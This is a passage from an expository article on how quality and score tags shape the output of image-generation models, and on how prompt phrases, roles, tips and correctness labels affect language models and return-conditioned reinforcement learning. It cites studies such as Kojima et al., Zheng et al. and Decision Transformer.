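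| Next best | score_8 | score_8, score_7_up and so on, down to score_4_up |

Each tag was meant to work separately, but the model learned to associate good pictures with the entire string. AstraliteHeart noticed this more than halfway through about three months of training. Switching to shorter tags at that point didn't help much, so the long string became the standard opening for prompts. PurpleSmartAI calls this a training issue and says "score_9" alone has a much weaker effect.

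In the original V6 captions, "score_9" always appeared with the same five other tags, so the model had no examples from which to learn what it did alone. The six tags were in effect one long name. By Bayes' rule, "score_9" should have been enough by itself, because only the best pictures carried it. "Score_8_up" was supposed to cover the top two bands, but it appeared only in the top one because captions in the second band used "score_8" instead.

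The developer intended "up" to mean "this grade or better". The model could learn that definition only from the pattern in which the tags occurred, and that pattern fit a simpler reading. AstraliteHeart compares the result to Clever Hans, a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was responding to its questioner's unintended body language. Both the model and the horse responded correctly to the usual cue, which hid that neither had learned the intended concept.

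Randomly dropping tags from the string would probably have prevented the problem. StarCoder's developers did this with star counts and file names. The evidence about V6 comes from its developer's observations, without published measurements, but anyone can check the basic claim by running both versions of a prompt with the same seed.

Models can better handle the opposite case, where tags never occurred together in training. NovelAI's first model popularised the opening "masterpiece, best quality", and makers of later models recommend it too. Yet several of them assign the two tags to separate score ranges, so no training picture should have carried both. The model has learned each tag separately and can presumably combine them, much as CTRL combined French with a politics forum. It is unclear whether the pair works better than "masterpiece" alone, and the recommendation may partly be habit.

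### Correcting the votes

Other developers kept the sites' votes and tried to correct them. Three prominent models, all descended from SDXL, turn votes into percentiles, which show how a picture ranks among others. Cagliostro Research Lab's *Animagine XL 3.1*, *Illustrious* and Laxhar Lab's *NoobAI XL 0.77* draw the lines in different places:

| Tag | Animagine XL 3.1 | Illustrious | NoobAI XL |
|---|---|---|---|
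| masterpiece | top 5% | top 8% | top 5% |
| best quality | next 10% | next 10% | next 10% |
| great quality | next 10% | not used | not used |
| good quality | next 25% | next 22% | next 25% |
| normal or average quality | next 25% | next 40% | next 30% |
| low or bad quality | next 15% | next 12% | not used |
| worst quality | bottom 10% | bottom 8% | bottom 30% |

The tags are less precise than they sound. "Worst quality" covers nearly a third of NoobAI's training pictures, so a user who puts it in the negative prompt steers the model away from a great deal of ordinary work. Laxhar Lab built NoobAI by further training an early version of Illustrious. Pictures near the 25th percentile were tagged "average quality" in the first round of training and "worst quality" in the second.

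Animagine corrects for content ratings, the site's marks for how sexual a picture is. In a set of 1,000 pictures, half safe and half explicit, the explicit ones might fill 45 of the 50 places in the top 5% if they attract more votes. A user who asks for a "masterpiece" would then get an explicit picture 90% of the time instead of 50%, just as "trending" brought in fantasy paintings. Ranking each half separately puts 25 pictures from each in the top group, so asking for a "masterpiece" doesn't change the mixture. Cagliostro Research Lab says only that it bases its tags on both scores and ratings to ensure a balanced distribution, which probably means it ranks pictures this way. Users choose the rating with separate tags, such as "safe" or "explicit".

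Park and colleagues found that scores on Danbooru varied with time as well as with the rating. If a site gains users, for instance, new pictures collect more votes than old ones did, and a total that was outstanding in 2010 may be unremarkable in 2022. A single ranking would make "masterpiece" partly a request for recent art. Park and colleagues therefore used a moving window, in which the number of votes needed for each grade changes over time. They also added age tags, from "oldest" for pictures up to about 2017 to "newest" for those from about 2023. A user can combine "masterpiece" with a tag for older art, and the training data should contain plenty of examples.

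NoobAI's training set combines Danbooru with e621. Laxhar Lab first normalises the scores by site and content rating, so that a vote on the busier site doesn't count for more. It treats age in nearly the opposite way to Illustrious. Because it wants the tags to "track user preferences in recent years", it applies a time decay to the scores before ranking all the pictures together. Laxhar Lab doesn't publish the decay formula, but given its aim, the decay presumably lowers the scores of older pictures. A picture from 2023 would then get a better grade than one from 2012 that was equally popular in its own time. The recommended prompts also favour newer pictures, with "newest" next to "masterpiece" and "old" in the negative prompt.

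Illustrious's tags show how a picture compared with others from its time, while NoobAI's are closer to a forecast of what today's users will like. Neither is more accurate, because they measure different things. Someone who enjoys the anime style of 2005 would do better with Illustrious, but a service that wants few complaints about its default look might prefer NoobAI's method.

The remaining fault on AstraliteHeart's list is the effect of favourite characters, and none of the three developers describes a correction for it. A mediocre drawing of a popular heroine can still outrank a good drawing of an obscure one. Ranking pictures within each character would help, but most characters have too few pictures for a "top 5%" to mean much.

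Animagine XL 3.1 has a second set of tags, based on scores from a classifier trained on anime art rather than on votes. They run from "very aesthetic" for scores above 0.71 to "very displeasing" for scores of 0.27 or below. Cagliostro Research Lab credits NovelAI as the inspiration. With both sets, users can in theory ask for a popular picture or a good-looking one, but they seldom separate the two because the recommended prompt includes "masterpiece, best quality, very aesthetic".

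### The look that comes with a high score

Users of Pony Diffusion V6 soon complained that the score tags changed a picture's style as well as its quality. The user guide *Pony Diffusion V6 XL Prompting Resources and Info* reports an impression, without measurements, that the tags push pictures towards western cartoon art and that lower scores do so less. In *What is score_9*, AstraliteHeart concedes that the tags have "some bias" and suggests leaving them out when using a LoRA, a small add-on file that teaches a model a particular style.

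PurpleSmartAI's treatment of artists probably made this worse. It removed their names from the captions so that nobody could use the model to copy a living artist. Without those names, the model has fewer words to which it can attach a style. A request for score_9 then draws on the styles of all the artists whom the ranker liked, in proportion to how often they earned the tag:

p(x|score_9) = Σ p(a|score_9) × p(x|a, score_9)

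Here a stands for an artist, and the sum runs over all artists. If a few similar artists produced a large share of the top pictures, the tag takes on their shared look. AstraliteHeart was aware of the trade-off and wrote in *Towards Pony Diffusion V7* that artists' names bring a "strong quality bias" and that models without them are at a considerable disadvantage.

Park and colleagues took the opposite view of what is fair to artists. They consider it exploitative to train on artists' work while hiding their names, because users then get the style and the artists get no credit. They would keep the names in the captions even if that leaves "a default style that may appear dull or unclear". PurpleSmartAI's policy protects artists from direct imitation, while Illustrious's lets people see whose work a picture draws on. Greg Rutkowski's experience suggests that artists do not always welcome credit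 alone.

Guidance and negative prompts can turn a mild preference into a uniform look. Suppose loose sketches make up 20% of the pictures tagged "worst quality" and 5% of those tagged "masterpiece". At a guidance scale of w = 1, a request for a masterpiece produces a sketch 5% of the time. At w = 5, a typical setting for these models, with "worst quality" as the negative prompt, the ideal formula gives about 0.01%. A real sampler won't match that figure, but it will also produce fewer sketches, even though the person grading the pictures had rated some sketches very highly.

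### Separate tags for style

AstraliteHeart responded by labelling style separately in V7, as *Captioning and prompting primer for V7* explains. AstraliteHeart trained a network to recognise which artist had made a picture. To do this, the network had to represent each picture as numbers, with similar styles close together. AstraliteHeart used those numbers to sort the training pictures into 2,048 groups and discarded the groups that weren't varied enough, which left about 1,800. Each caption then included a tag such as "style_cluster_430", which stands for a style that several artists share.

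V7 also went back to a single score tag, but this time the tag was too weak. According to the model's card, *Pony V7*, score_9 doesn't necessarily improve the result. AstraliteHeart suspects several causes. V7 uses the T5 text encoder instead of CLIP, and the model has trouble separating style from content, so the word "portrait" can force a photographic look regardless of the style tags. The training captions were also nearly all long and detailed. AstraliteHeart ran many experiments but found no change that made much difference.

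Part of the weakness may have a simpler explanation. *Captioning and prompting primer for V7* says that scores no longer have much impact when the prompt also includes a style cluster and a description of the style. If score_9 worked in V6 largely by supplying an attractive style, it would add little to a prompt that already specifies one. This fits the idea that detailed captions made the ArtStation phrases less useful. But V7 changed the text encoder, the captions and the underlying model at the same time, so its results can't confirm that explanation.

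Users seem to have lost some convenience. One user in the discussion *Feedback after release* found it much easier to get pleasing pictures from V6 but could get better ones from V7 with enough effort. They thought the style clusters were powerful and regretted that nobody had documented what the clusters looked like.

### Anima and the complaint about score tags

CircleStone Labs and Comfy Org made Anima, an illustration model with 2 billion parameters. CircleStone Labs' *Anima* lists two sets of quality tags for the model. The first runs from "masterpiece" to "worst quality" and comes from people's votes, and the second runs from score_9 to score_1 and comes from the Pony V7 ranker. Users can combine the sets or ignore both.

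In *Pony scoring system concerns*, shiboishi objected to the second set when a preview appeared. This user argues that the high-score tags add an "AI slop" look, override the artist's style requested in the prompt, and spoil the intended shading. According to shiboishi, leaving the tags out doesn't solve the problem, because good anatomy and composition are "locked behind" them, and asking for score_6 weakens the look but makes the anatomy worse.

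CircleStone Labs replied that it had randomly left out the quality tags half of the time during training. The model therefore trained as much without them as with them, and they were entirely optional. This answers the fear that a prompt without score tags won't work properly, and answers it well, but it doesn't address the complaint about anatomy. If most pictures with well-drawn hands share one look, then adding score_9 to a prompt brings both the hands and the look, and omitting it loses both, however often the developer dropped the tag in training.

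In a second discussion, *Potential selection bias in the dataset scoring pipeline (ai-generated tag behavior)*, VOIDER reported a small test in which adding the tag "ai-generated" to Anima's prompt consistently produced higher scores from the Pony V7 ranker and another scorer. Baidu had made a similar criticism of the LAION predictor. VOIDER worried that the ranker had filled Anima's training set with AI-looking pictures. A CircleStone developer found 230 pictures with that tag among several million, and explained that the ranker had been used only to label the pictures after the set was complete, not to select them.

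VOIDER accepted this but argued that leaving the tags out half the time would spread the ranker's taste into the model's default output. The formula from Bayes' rule gives that argument little support, because labels don't change which pictures are in the training set, and the half that appear without tags are a random sample of it. Any AI-made pictures that slipped in unnoticed would affect the default output even if nobody had scored them. A real network may still mix up what it learns with and without a tag. The right test for this, which VOIDER proposed, is to train the same model on the same pictures with no score tags.

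Other users tried putting score_9 in the negative prompt to get more realistic pictures. One was sure it was essential. Another saw a less plastic look with the same prompt and settings, but in a modified version of Anima. A third noticed hardly any effect. None of them reported a blind comparison over many seeds, so these trials are best treated as impressions. The claim that high scores tie anatomy to a particular look has even less evidence. A proper test would hold the artist's tag and the seeds constant, change only the score tag, and ask people who don't know which score tag was used to judge the hands and the style separately.

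CircleStone Labs' advice has since moved somewhat closer to the critics' view. For the base model it recommends "masterpiece, best quality, score_7", which is two steps below the top score. It also made a separate version, Anima-Aesthetic, which had reached version 1.0 by July 2026 according to ComfyUI Wiki's *Anima Receives Turbo v1.0 and Aesthetic v1.0* (2026). CircleStone trained this version further on only high-quality pictures, with all quality tags removed from the captions. In one edition of the model's card, it advises against using score tags with this version because they can push the pictures "too hard into slop territory". In another, it only suggests removing them if the output looks overworked.

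Anima-Aesthetic is a return to filtering. Its users get the preferred look without prompting for it and can't turn it off by leaving out a tag. But CircleStone still offers the base version, whose default style it describes as very plain and neutral, so users can avoid the preferred look by switching models.

Ranking pictures within each style would be closer to the vote corrections. If the best 5% of sketches and the best 5% of glossy paintings both carried score_9, the tag would favour neither style. Pony V7 had the style groups needed for this, although AstraliteHeart doesn't mention using them that way. The ranker would still have to recognise a good sketch, and small groups would make the percentiles unreliable.

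Models built on Anima differ in their use of quality tags. The additional training for *AnimaYume* deliberately left out quality score tags. *kirazuri anima* kept "masterpiece" and "best quality" and added "aesthetic" and "very aesthetic" to steer towards a different look, which its description calls "a kind of house model bias".

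## Phrases that ask language models for better answers, 2021 to 2026

A prompt can signal quality without a quality tag, because a language model also responds to how well its prompt is written. In 2021 OpenAI trained Codex, a family of models with up to 12 billion parameters, on 159 gigabytes of Python code from GitHub. Chen, Tworek and colleagues (2021) found in *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code* that these models wrote worse code when the prompt contained code with mistakes.

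The test used programming problems from HumanEval. For 30 of them, Chen and colleagues wrote a solution with a subtle bug, the kind that often gives a wrong answer without an error message. The models then had to solve 158 problems, each preceded by three solved examples. The example solutions were all correct in one version of the prompt and all buggy in another.

The models did worse after the buggy examples, and the gap grew with model size. Adding an instruction to "write correct code even if the previous code contains bugs" helped only a little. Even with no examples, Codex wrote clearly worse code than it was capable of. Chen and colleagues thought it unlikely that the bugs simply confused the models, since GitHub contains plenty of code with such mistakes.

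### Why a predictor matches its context

Codex learned to predict what comes next in a file, whatever the file's quality. *Prompt Programming for Large Language Models* (2021) points out that a system that predicts language has to predict how people actually use it. Someone who has just written three faulty functions will probably write another, so an accurate prediction includes the likely mistakes.

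An invented example shows how strong this effect can be. Half the code in a training set comes from careful programmers, who put a bug in 10% of their functions, and half comes from careless ones, who put a bug in 50%. The model has to guess which kind of programmer wrote the prompt:

p(bug | prompt) = 0.1 × p(careful | prompt) + 0.5 × p(careless | prompt)

Careful programmers are also twice as likely to write a comment promising correct code. Bayes' rule then gives these figures:

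| Prompt | Chance that the author is careful | Chance of a bug in the next function |
|---|---|---|
| No earlier code | 50% | 30% |
| Comment promising correct code | 67% | 23% |
| Three correct functions | 85% | 16% |
| Three buggy functions | 0.8% | 49.7% |
| Three buggy functions and the comment | 1.6% | 49.4% |

The comment helps when the model has no other cues, but it hardly matters after three bugs. This would explain why the instruction helped Codex so little.

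The example also suggests why the gap grew with model size. A model that can't detect subtle bugs would treat both sets of examples alike and produce bugs 30% of the time after either. A larger model detects more of them and adjusts its prediction. The growing gap is evidence that the larger models had learned something about the difference between correct and faulty code, although nobody had labelled either. Chen and colleagues called the result misalignment, because the models could write better code than they did, and expected the problem to get worse as models improved.

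Some phrases that people add to prompts for language models are meant to shift this kind of guess, and others change the task. They may ask for a procedure, name a source, claim expertise, offer a reward or give an order. The comment about a correct solution, which raised StarCoder's score on one test and lowered it on another, was an attempt to shift the guess.

### Asking for a procedure

The most famous of these phrases is "Let's think step by step". In *Large Language Models are Zero-Shot Reasoners*, Kojima, Gu and colleagues (2022) placed it at the start of the model's answer, let the model continue, and then asked for the final result. They mainly used text-davinci-002, an OpenAI model from the GPT-3 family. Its accuracy rose from 17.7% to 78.7% on MultiArith, a set of multi-step arithmetic word problems, and from 10.4% to 40.7% on the harder school problems of GSM8K. On a test of common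 sense that needs little calculation, its accuracy fell from 68.8% to 64.6%. Google's PaLM, with 540 billion parameters, made similarly large gains, but small models didn't benefit.

Kojima and colleagues also compared 16 phrases on MultiArith, including these:

| Opening of the answer | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| "Let's think step by step." | 78.7% |
| "First," | 77.3% |
| "Let's think about this logically." | 74.5% |
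| "Let's think" | 57.5% |
| "Don't think. Just feel." | 18.8% |
| "Let's think step by step but reach an incorrect answer." | 18.7% |
| No phrase | 17.7% |
| "Abrakadabra!" | 15.5% |

"First," contains no praise and no mention of thinking, yet it did almost as well as the best phrase. It opens a list of steps, and a model that writes out its steps can use the result of each step in the next. The gain came from writing out the steps, and the model didn't need to associate the phrase with good answers.

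*Large Language Models Are Human-Level Prompt Engineers* (2022) describes an automatic search for a better wording. The researchers collected step-by-step solutions from a model, discarded the wrong ones, and searched for the opening that made the correct ones most likely. The search found a longer version of the phrase that ended "to be sure we have the right answer". With this version, the model solved 82.0% of the MultiArith problems, compared with 78.7% for the original phrase, and 43.0% of the GSM8K problems, compared with 40.7%. Asking for the right answer therefore added at most 3.3 points on MultiArith and 2.3 on GSM8K, compared with the 61 and 30 points gained by asking for steps, and some of the improvement may be due to other changes in the wording.

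Those gains belong to the models of 2022. Pushkin, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Soft Guidance Starts to Outperform CoT Prompting as LLMs Improve*, repeated the test on GSM8K with three small models from 2024:

| Model | Question alone | With "Let's think step by step" |
|---|---|---|
| Mathstral 7B | 83.8% | 86.1% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 88.6% | 90.9% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 67.3% | 81.4% |

Mathstral, a model trained for mathematics, writes out its working without being asked. Llama sometimes gives an answer first and then justifies it, so the phrase could still improve its answers a lot.

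Pushkin and colleagues also tried putting worked examples in the prompt, long the standard way to test such models. With examples written by people, Mathstral's accuracy fell to 74.2% at best. With its own earlier solutions as examples, it reached 83.6%, almost the same as with no examples. The researchers think the human examples distract the model by making it adapt to someone else's style. As with Codex, the model matched what was in the prompt, but here correct solutions in an unfamiliar format lowered its accuracy.

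The phrase also has limited effect on harder questions. *QuantumBench* (2025), a test of quantum science, added it to prompts for ten models without built-in reasoning. Weak models improved little, and strong models still failed the questions they had failed without it.

Developers have since trained reasoning models to generate working before they answer, and to do it well, without needing the phrase. OpenAI's *Reasoning best practices* describes o3 and o4-mini as models trained to think longer that need different prompts from its older GPT models. According to The Decoder, the company advised users to leave out "think step by step" with such models because the behaviour was already built in. OpenAI now recommends GPT-6.2 Astra, another reasoning model, for most work of this kind.

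### Naming a source

A phrase such as "according to Wikipedia" is a request for text like that of a particular source, and a web address at the head of a training document can work in much the same way. Weller, Marone and colleagues (2023) measured in *According to* whether models produce such text. They cut each answer into overlapping strings of 25 characters and calculated the share that appeared exactly in Wikipedia. For ordinary text from a mixed collection, the share was about 17%.

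They tested a dozen phrases on ChatGPT as it was in 2023. The table shows some of the results for Natural Questions, a set of real search queries, and for TriviaQA, a set of quiz questions.

| Words added after the question | Overlap with Wikipedia (Natural Questions) | Correct (Natural Questions) | Correct (TriviaQA) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 32.8% | 32.9% | 77.8% |
| "Answer according to Wikipedia." | 34.3% | 34.8% | 78.8% |
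| "Respond to this question using only information that can be attributed to Wikipedia." | 37.0% | 33.9% | 76.6% |
| "As an expert editor for Wikipedia, I am confident in the following answer." | 33.0% | 30.2% | 73.2% |
| "Respond by using information from Reddit in your response." | 26.5% | 31.6% | 75.8% |

The models responded to the name of the source, since asking for Reddit reduced the overlap with Wikipedia. The effect on accuracy was smaller and less consistent. The phrase that produced the most quotation raised accuracy on one set of questions but lowered it on the other. Even a faithful quotation may not answer the question asked, and one model given such a prompt completed Smokey Bear's slogan about forest fires as "Only you can remember".

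The expert editor phrase had the worst results in this table on both sets of questions. It also names Wikipedia, but it adds a claim of status and confidence, and it barely increased the overlap. Something in that claim seems to have led the model to give slightly fewer correct answers, though we can't tell from one sentence whether the cause was the expertise, the confidence or the odd phrasing.

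### Claiming expertise

Many prompting guides recommend opening with a role, such as "You are a lawyer". Zheng, Pei and colleagues (2023), in *When "A Helpful Assistant" Is Not Really Helpful*, tested 162 roles on 2,410 multiple-choice questions from MMLU, a broad test of school and professional knowledge. The study, which they later extended to models from 2024, covered nine open models with 3 to 72 billion parameters.

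No role did significantly better than the plain question. Most made no significant difference, and some lowered accuracy. Roles from the same field as the question did slightly better than other roles.

When Zheng and colleagues picked the best role for each question after seeing the answers, accuracy rose significantly. A model that gets 162 attempts at a multiple-choice question will usually answer correctly at least once, even if the roles only vary its guesses at random, so the increase doesn't show that each question has a suitable expert. If the roles had a systematic effect, a program should be able to learn which one to use, but the programs that Zheng and colleagues tried often did no better than choosing a role at random.

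Hu, Rostami and Thomason (2026), in *Expert Personas Improve LLM Alignment but Damage Accuracy*, found a clearer pattern by separating factual questions from open-ended tasks. On MMLU, accuracy fell from 71.6% without a role to 68.0% with a brief one and 66.3% with a long description of an expert. They also used MT-Bench, a set of open-ended tasks on which another language model grades each answer out of 10. Long descriptions of a suitable expert changed the grades as follows:

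| Task | Change in grade |
|---|---|
| Extracting information from a text | +0.65 |
| Science and engineering | +0.60 |
| Reasoning | +0.40 |
| Mathematics | −0.10 |
| Humanities | −0.20 |
| Coding | −0.65 |

Hu and colleagues argue that giving a model a role helps with what it learned in post-training, such as format and tone, but interferes with its recall of facts from pretraining. In one example, a model drafted an email asking a supervisor for feedback on a financial report. When given the role of a writer, it added a subject line and a numbered list of points to comment on, and its grade rose from 7 to 9. In another, a model correctly calculated the chance of rolling at least 3 with two dice, but got it wrong when given the role of a mathematician.

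The email is tidier, but a language model graded it, and a busy supervisor might have preferred the shorter one. Part of the gain on open-ended tasks may therefore reflect the grader's preferences. The effect on safety is easier to interpret. Describing the model as a safety monitor raised its refusal rate for harmful requests from 53.2% to 70.9% on one test.

Two of the six models had learned to reason from the output of DeepSeek's R1, a reasoning model. Every role improved these two models' grades for reasoning, coding and science, even roles unrelated to the task. Hu and colleagues concluded that any long opening triggered their learned reasoning, and that the role's expertise didn't cause the gain.

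### Tips, orders and encouragement

Users have also promised models money. The largest test of this here comes from economists, who wanted to know whether people in online experiments could pass their paid tasks to an AI. Belotti, Coniglio and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial Effort*, gave eight such tasks to 23 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, the newest of them GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. The tasks included adding numbers, solving small sudokus and copying distorted text, and each model did each task 20 times under five different prompts:

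| Prompt | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| Task only | 68.5% |
| No bonus | 68.1% |
| Bonus of $0.50 for each correct answer | 68.6% |
| "You are a human participant", no bonus | 68.6% |
| "You are a human participant", with the bonus | 68.6% |

None of the differences was statistically significant. Each average is based on 3,680 answers, so a real gain of more than about three points would probably have shown up. Individual models sometimes gained or lost up to 10 points on one task, which is two answers out of 20, but the direction changed from task to task as it would by chance.

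Belotti and colleagues argue that a model cannot hold back effort because each query sets off a fixed computation, but this is doubtful for reasoning models, which can write more or less working before they answer. The experiment set reasoning effort to "high" for models with that setting, which left less room for a promised tip to affect the results. All eight tasks also have a single right answer, so the scores don't measure other effects a tip might have, such as making an essay longer or more polite.

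Ordering a model to answer worked no better than offering it money. In *Prompting Science Report 1*, from the Wharton School, Meincke, Mollick and colleagues (2025) compared "Please answer the following question" with "I order you to answer the following question". They asked GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini 198 graduate-level science questions, repeating each question 100 times with each wording.

Wording made a large difference on some individual questions. GPT-4o answered one question correctly 61 percentage points more often with one wording, and another 63 points more often with the other. Across all the questions, these differences nearly cancelled out. The only significant overall difference was that GPT-4o mini answered more questions correctly most of the time when asked politely, and this appeared under only one of the three standards used.

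Differences of 60 points are far too large to be chance, but they don't show that the models respond to politeness itself. Meincke and colleagues had set the randomness of the output to zero, so when two answers are almost equally likely, any small change of wording can switch the model from one to the other, which it then repeats. A user can't exploit this without already knowing the answer. An instruction about the format of the answer had a more reliable effect. Without it, the share of questions that GPT-4o got right all 100 times fell by 8.6 points, though the share it got right most of the time hardly changed.

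Emotional language in prompts seems to affect the tone of replies more than their accuracy. In *The Role of Emotional Stimuli and Intensity*, Patel, Liang and colleagues (2026) added expressions of joy, encouragement, anger or insecurity to prompts for GPT-4o mini. Accuracy on factual questions changed by about 2% at most. They also asked the model to compare replies to prompts with and without the emotional words and choose the more positive one. For feedback on mathematical solutions, it chose the reply to the encouraging prompt 73% of the time, where 50% would mean no effect.

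That figure applies to encouragement written by GPT-4o mini. With encouragement written by people it was 48%, and for poems only 39%. The same model wrote most of the prompts, answered them and judged the answers, and Patel and colleagues ran no significance tests. The small change in accuracy agrees with the better experiments, but the claim that encouragement makes a model flatter its user needs testing in a larger study with several models. An order and an angry remark are milder than a threat, so these results don't show what a threat would do.

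### What post-training changes

Post-training makes a model more likely to give answers that raters prefer. In the example of the two kinds of programmer, it might raise the share of careful answers from 50% to 95%, which would lower the chance of a bug with no earlier code from 30% to 12%. Adding the comment that promises correct code would then lower that chance only from 12% to 11%, compared with 30% to 23% before post-training. The model still distinguishes careful from careless work, but the phrase has little effect because most answers are already careful. No phrase in this example can bring the chance of a bug below 10%, because even the careful programmers make mistakes that often.

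Post-training weakens a phrase's effect only if it already teaches the model to do what the phrase asks. Text-davinci-002 had been through post-training, yet "Let's think step by step" still added 61 points on MultiArith. Kojima and colleagues note that the model's training hadn't been designed for multi-step reasoning. Once developers trained models on worked solutions, as with Mathstral and Qwen2.5, the phrase added about two points on GSM8K.

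Post-training can even strengthen the effect of a phrase if it specifies something the training left open, such as a source or tone. Raters can't decide in advance which one a user wants, so the request still adds information. Weller and colleagues compared T5, a Google model, with FLAN-T5, a version trained to follow instructions. Asking for Wikipedia roughly doubled how much FLAN-T5 quoted from it but made almost no difference to T5. Hu and colleagues likewise found that the models most heavily trained to follow an opening instruction reacted most to a role. Their MMLU scores fell more, and their safety improved more.

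These comparisons fit the explanation but don't prove that it applies to words of praise. A direct test would measure the effect of the same phrase, such as "a correct solution", on one model before and after post-training.

### When a phrase stops working

A phrase may have no effect because the model already gives the best answer it can, because it never associated those words with better answers, or because the task is too hard for it. The score stays the same in all three cases, so a phrase that doesn't work is poor evidence that the model has no notion of quality. It does show that those words don't improve the model's answers on that task.

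Asking for worse work can be more informative than asking for better work. When Kojima and colleagues asked for steps that led to an incorrect answer, accuracy dropped from 78.7% to 18.7%. The drop alone proves little, since a model can introduce errors into a calculation without being able to solve it correctly. Multiple-choice questions would be a stricter test. With four options, random guessing is right 25% of the time, so a model that scores far below 25% when asked for wrong answers must be able to identify many of the right ones. Codex's response to subtle bugs is similar evidence, because it depended on a difference that was not stated in the prompt.

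Most of these tests also count only correct answers, so they can't show what a model treats as a good explanation or a well-written letter. Roles and encouragement seemed to change these kinds of writing the most.

Chen and colleagues suggested that developers could label training code by quality and then put the "high quality" label in every prompt, so that nobody would have to search for the right words to get Codex's better code. The label's effect would depend on how well someone had graded the code rather than on what careful programmers happen to write in their comments.

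## Scores and "good" tokens as prompts, 2021 to 2023

When the Codex team suggested prompting with quality labels, reinforcement learning researchers were already trying something similar with games and simulated robots. In *Decision Transformer*, Chen, Lu and colleagues (2021) trained a model on recordings of past play, marked with the score that followed, and then prompted it with a high score. As with any quality label, the question is whether asking for a high score can produce better output than the training data contain.

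### A score as a prompt

Reinforcement learning usually works by trial and error, but Decision Transformer learns only from a fixed set of recordings, in which each step has three parts:

R₁, s₁, a₁, R₂, s₂, a₂, …

Here s is the situation, a is the player's action, and R is the return-to-go, the total reward the player collects from that step to the end. A player who earns 2, 0 and then 3 points has returns-to-go of 5, 3 and 3. The model learns to predict each action from everything before it, just as a language model predicts the next word. To use it, a person enters the total they want and the starting situation. The program subtracts each reward from that total as the model earns it, so the number in the prompt is always the amount still to be earned.

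The recordings don't have to show good play. In one test, a player had to pick up a key in one room, cross an empty room and reach a door in a third, and earned a reward only at the door. Random actions succeeded 3.1% of the time. After training on 10,000 recordings of random actions, Decision Transformer succeeded 94.6% of the time when prompted for success. A model trained to copy all the recordings, without scores, succeeded 1.6% of the time.

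A third model copied only the successful recordings and did just as well as Decision Transformer, at 95.1%. This is again a choice between labelling and filtering, and the result depended on the amount of data. On simulated robots with plenty of recordings, Decision Transformer averaged 56.1 on a scale where an expert scores 100, and copying the best tenth of the data gave 56.7. On Atari video games, Chen, Lu and colleagues used only 1% of a standard set of recordings. In Breakout, on a scale where a professional player scores 100, Decision Transformer scored 267.5, copying the best tenth gave 28.5, and copying everything gave 138.9. Decision Transformer did better than copying the best tenth in all four games, though in Qbert copying the best quarter, or everything, worked about as well. With so few recordings, a model seems to need the bad ones too, if only to learn how the game works.

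### Labels for correct and incorrect programs

DeepMind used a label of this kind in AlphaCode, a system for programming contests. *Competition-Level Code Generation with AlphaCode* (2022) describes a training set in which a typical problem came with hundreds of submitted programs. Only 27% of the C++ programs and just under half of the Python and Java programs were correct. Copying them all would have taught the model to make contestants' mistakes. DeepMind's researchers kept the incorrect programs but added a line to each problem description stating whether the program that followed was correct. When AlphaCode wrote its own programs, the line always described the program to come as correct.

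This looks like the comment about a "correct implementation" that the StarCoder team found by trial, but here the developers had added the words deliberately and checked what they meant. In practice, "correct" meant that a program passed the available tests, which can be incomplete. The researchers checked 50 problems that a model had apparently solved under the original tests and found that 62% of the programs were wrong. After they wrote many more tests and dropped poorly tested problems, 4% were wrong.

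They measured the label's effect on a version with about one billion parameters. The model wrote many programs for each problem, discarded those that failed the example tests in the problem description, and submitted ten of the rest. The table shows the percentage of problems it solved.

| Programs written per problem | Without the correctness label | With it |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 6.8% | 10.6% |
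| 10,000 | 13.7% | 16.6% |
| 100,000 | 19.3% | 20.2% |
| 1,000,000 | 22.4% | 23.2% |

The label raised the solve rate by more than half when the model wrote 1,000 programs but made hardly any difference with a million, where the margins of error overlap. This is probably because asking for correct programs makes them a larger share of what the model writes, but rarely lets it solve a problem it could never have solved without the label. A model that writes a million programs will produce the rare correct one anyway, and the example tests help to pick it out. The label may not account for all of the gain, because when the researchers added it, they also trained the model to predict whether a program was correct.

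The descriptions also gave each problem's difficulty rating and the techniques it called for. Contestants can't see either during a contest, so AlphaCode filled them in at random. The random values lowered the solve rate from 7.7% to 6.8% with 1,000 programs, and may have raised it from 21.9% to 22.4% with a million. The researchers think the random values made the programs more varied. A label can therefore be useful even when the user doesn't know the right value, as long as there is another way to sort the results.

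### Asking for more than the data contain

Chen, Lu and colleagues varied the score they asked for and found that the score the model achieved generally rose with it. In the Atari game Seaquest, they asked for a higher score than any in the recorded games, and concluded that the model could sometimes go beyond its data. The example is modest because the model's usual Seaquest score was 2.5, on a scale where a professional scores 100, and the best score in a set of poor recordings is easier to exceed.

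Brandfonbrener, Bietti and colleagues (2022), in *When does return-conditioned supervised learning work for offline reinforcement learning?*, worked out what such a model learns in the ideal case of unlimited data. Write g for the total reward the user asks for. By Bayes' rule, the chance of taking action a in situation s is

p(a|s, g) = p(a|s) × p(g|s, a) / p(g|s)

All the terms on the right describe the recorded players. Requesting g gives more weight to the actions they took that tended to lead to g. If nobody ever took an action, p(a|s) is zero and no request can raise it. If nobody ever earned g, the formula divides zero by zero and is undefined. The model still acts, as it did in Seaquest, but its behaviour then depends on how the network happens to generalise.

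Brandfonbrener and colleagues also proved how far the result can fall short of the request. Their guarantee needs recordings that earned the requested total, actions that nearly always have the same effect, and a request that shrinks by each reward earned, as Decision Transformer's does. With rewards between 0 and 1 at each step, the average shortfall is at most

ε × (1/α + 2) × H²

where ε is the chance that an action has an unexpected result, α is the share of recordings that earned the requested total, and H is the number of steps. For a ten-step task with ε = 0.001 and α = 0.1, the shortfall is at most 1.2 points out of a possible 10. If only 1% of the recordings earned that total, the limit rises to 10.2 points, which is more than the maximum score, and the guarantee is worthless. Even a full guarantee only promises the score requested, so the user also has to know what score to ask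 for.

Asking a model for a high score can fail when chance affects the outcome, because a high score may reflect luck rather than skill. Suppose one action always scores 0.99, while another scores 1 once in a hundred times and otherwise nothing. Only the second can score 1, so a model asked for 1 takes it every time and scores 0.01 on average. Asking for 0.99 would solve the problem here, but Brandfonbrener and colleagues give a second case in which no request works. The good action scores 1 in 99% of attempts, but players took it only 1% of the time. The bad action scores 1 in 1% of attempts, and they took it 99% of the time. Each action therefore produced half the wins, so a model asked for a win chooses each half the time. *You Can't Count on Luck* (2022) reports the same weakness and a remedy that did much better on tasks involving chance.

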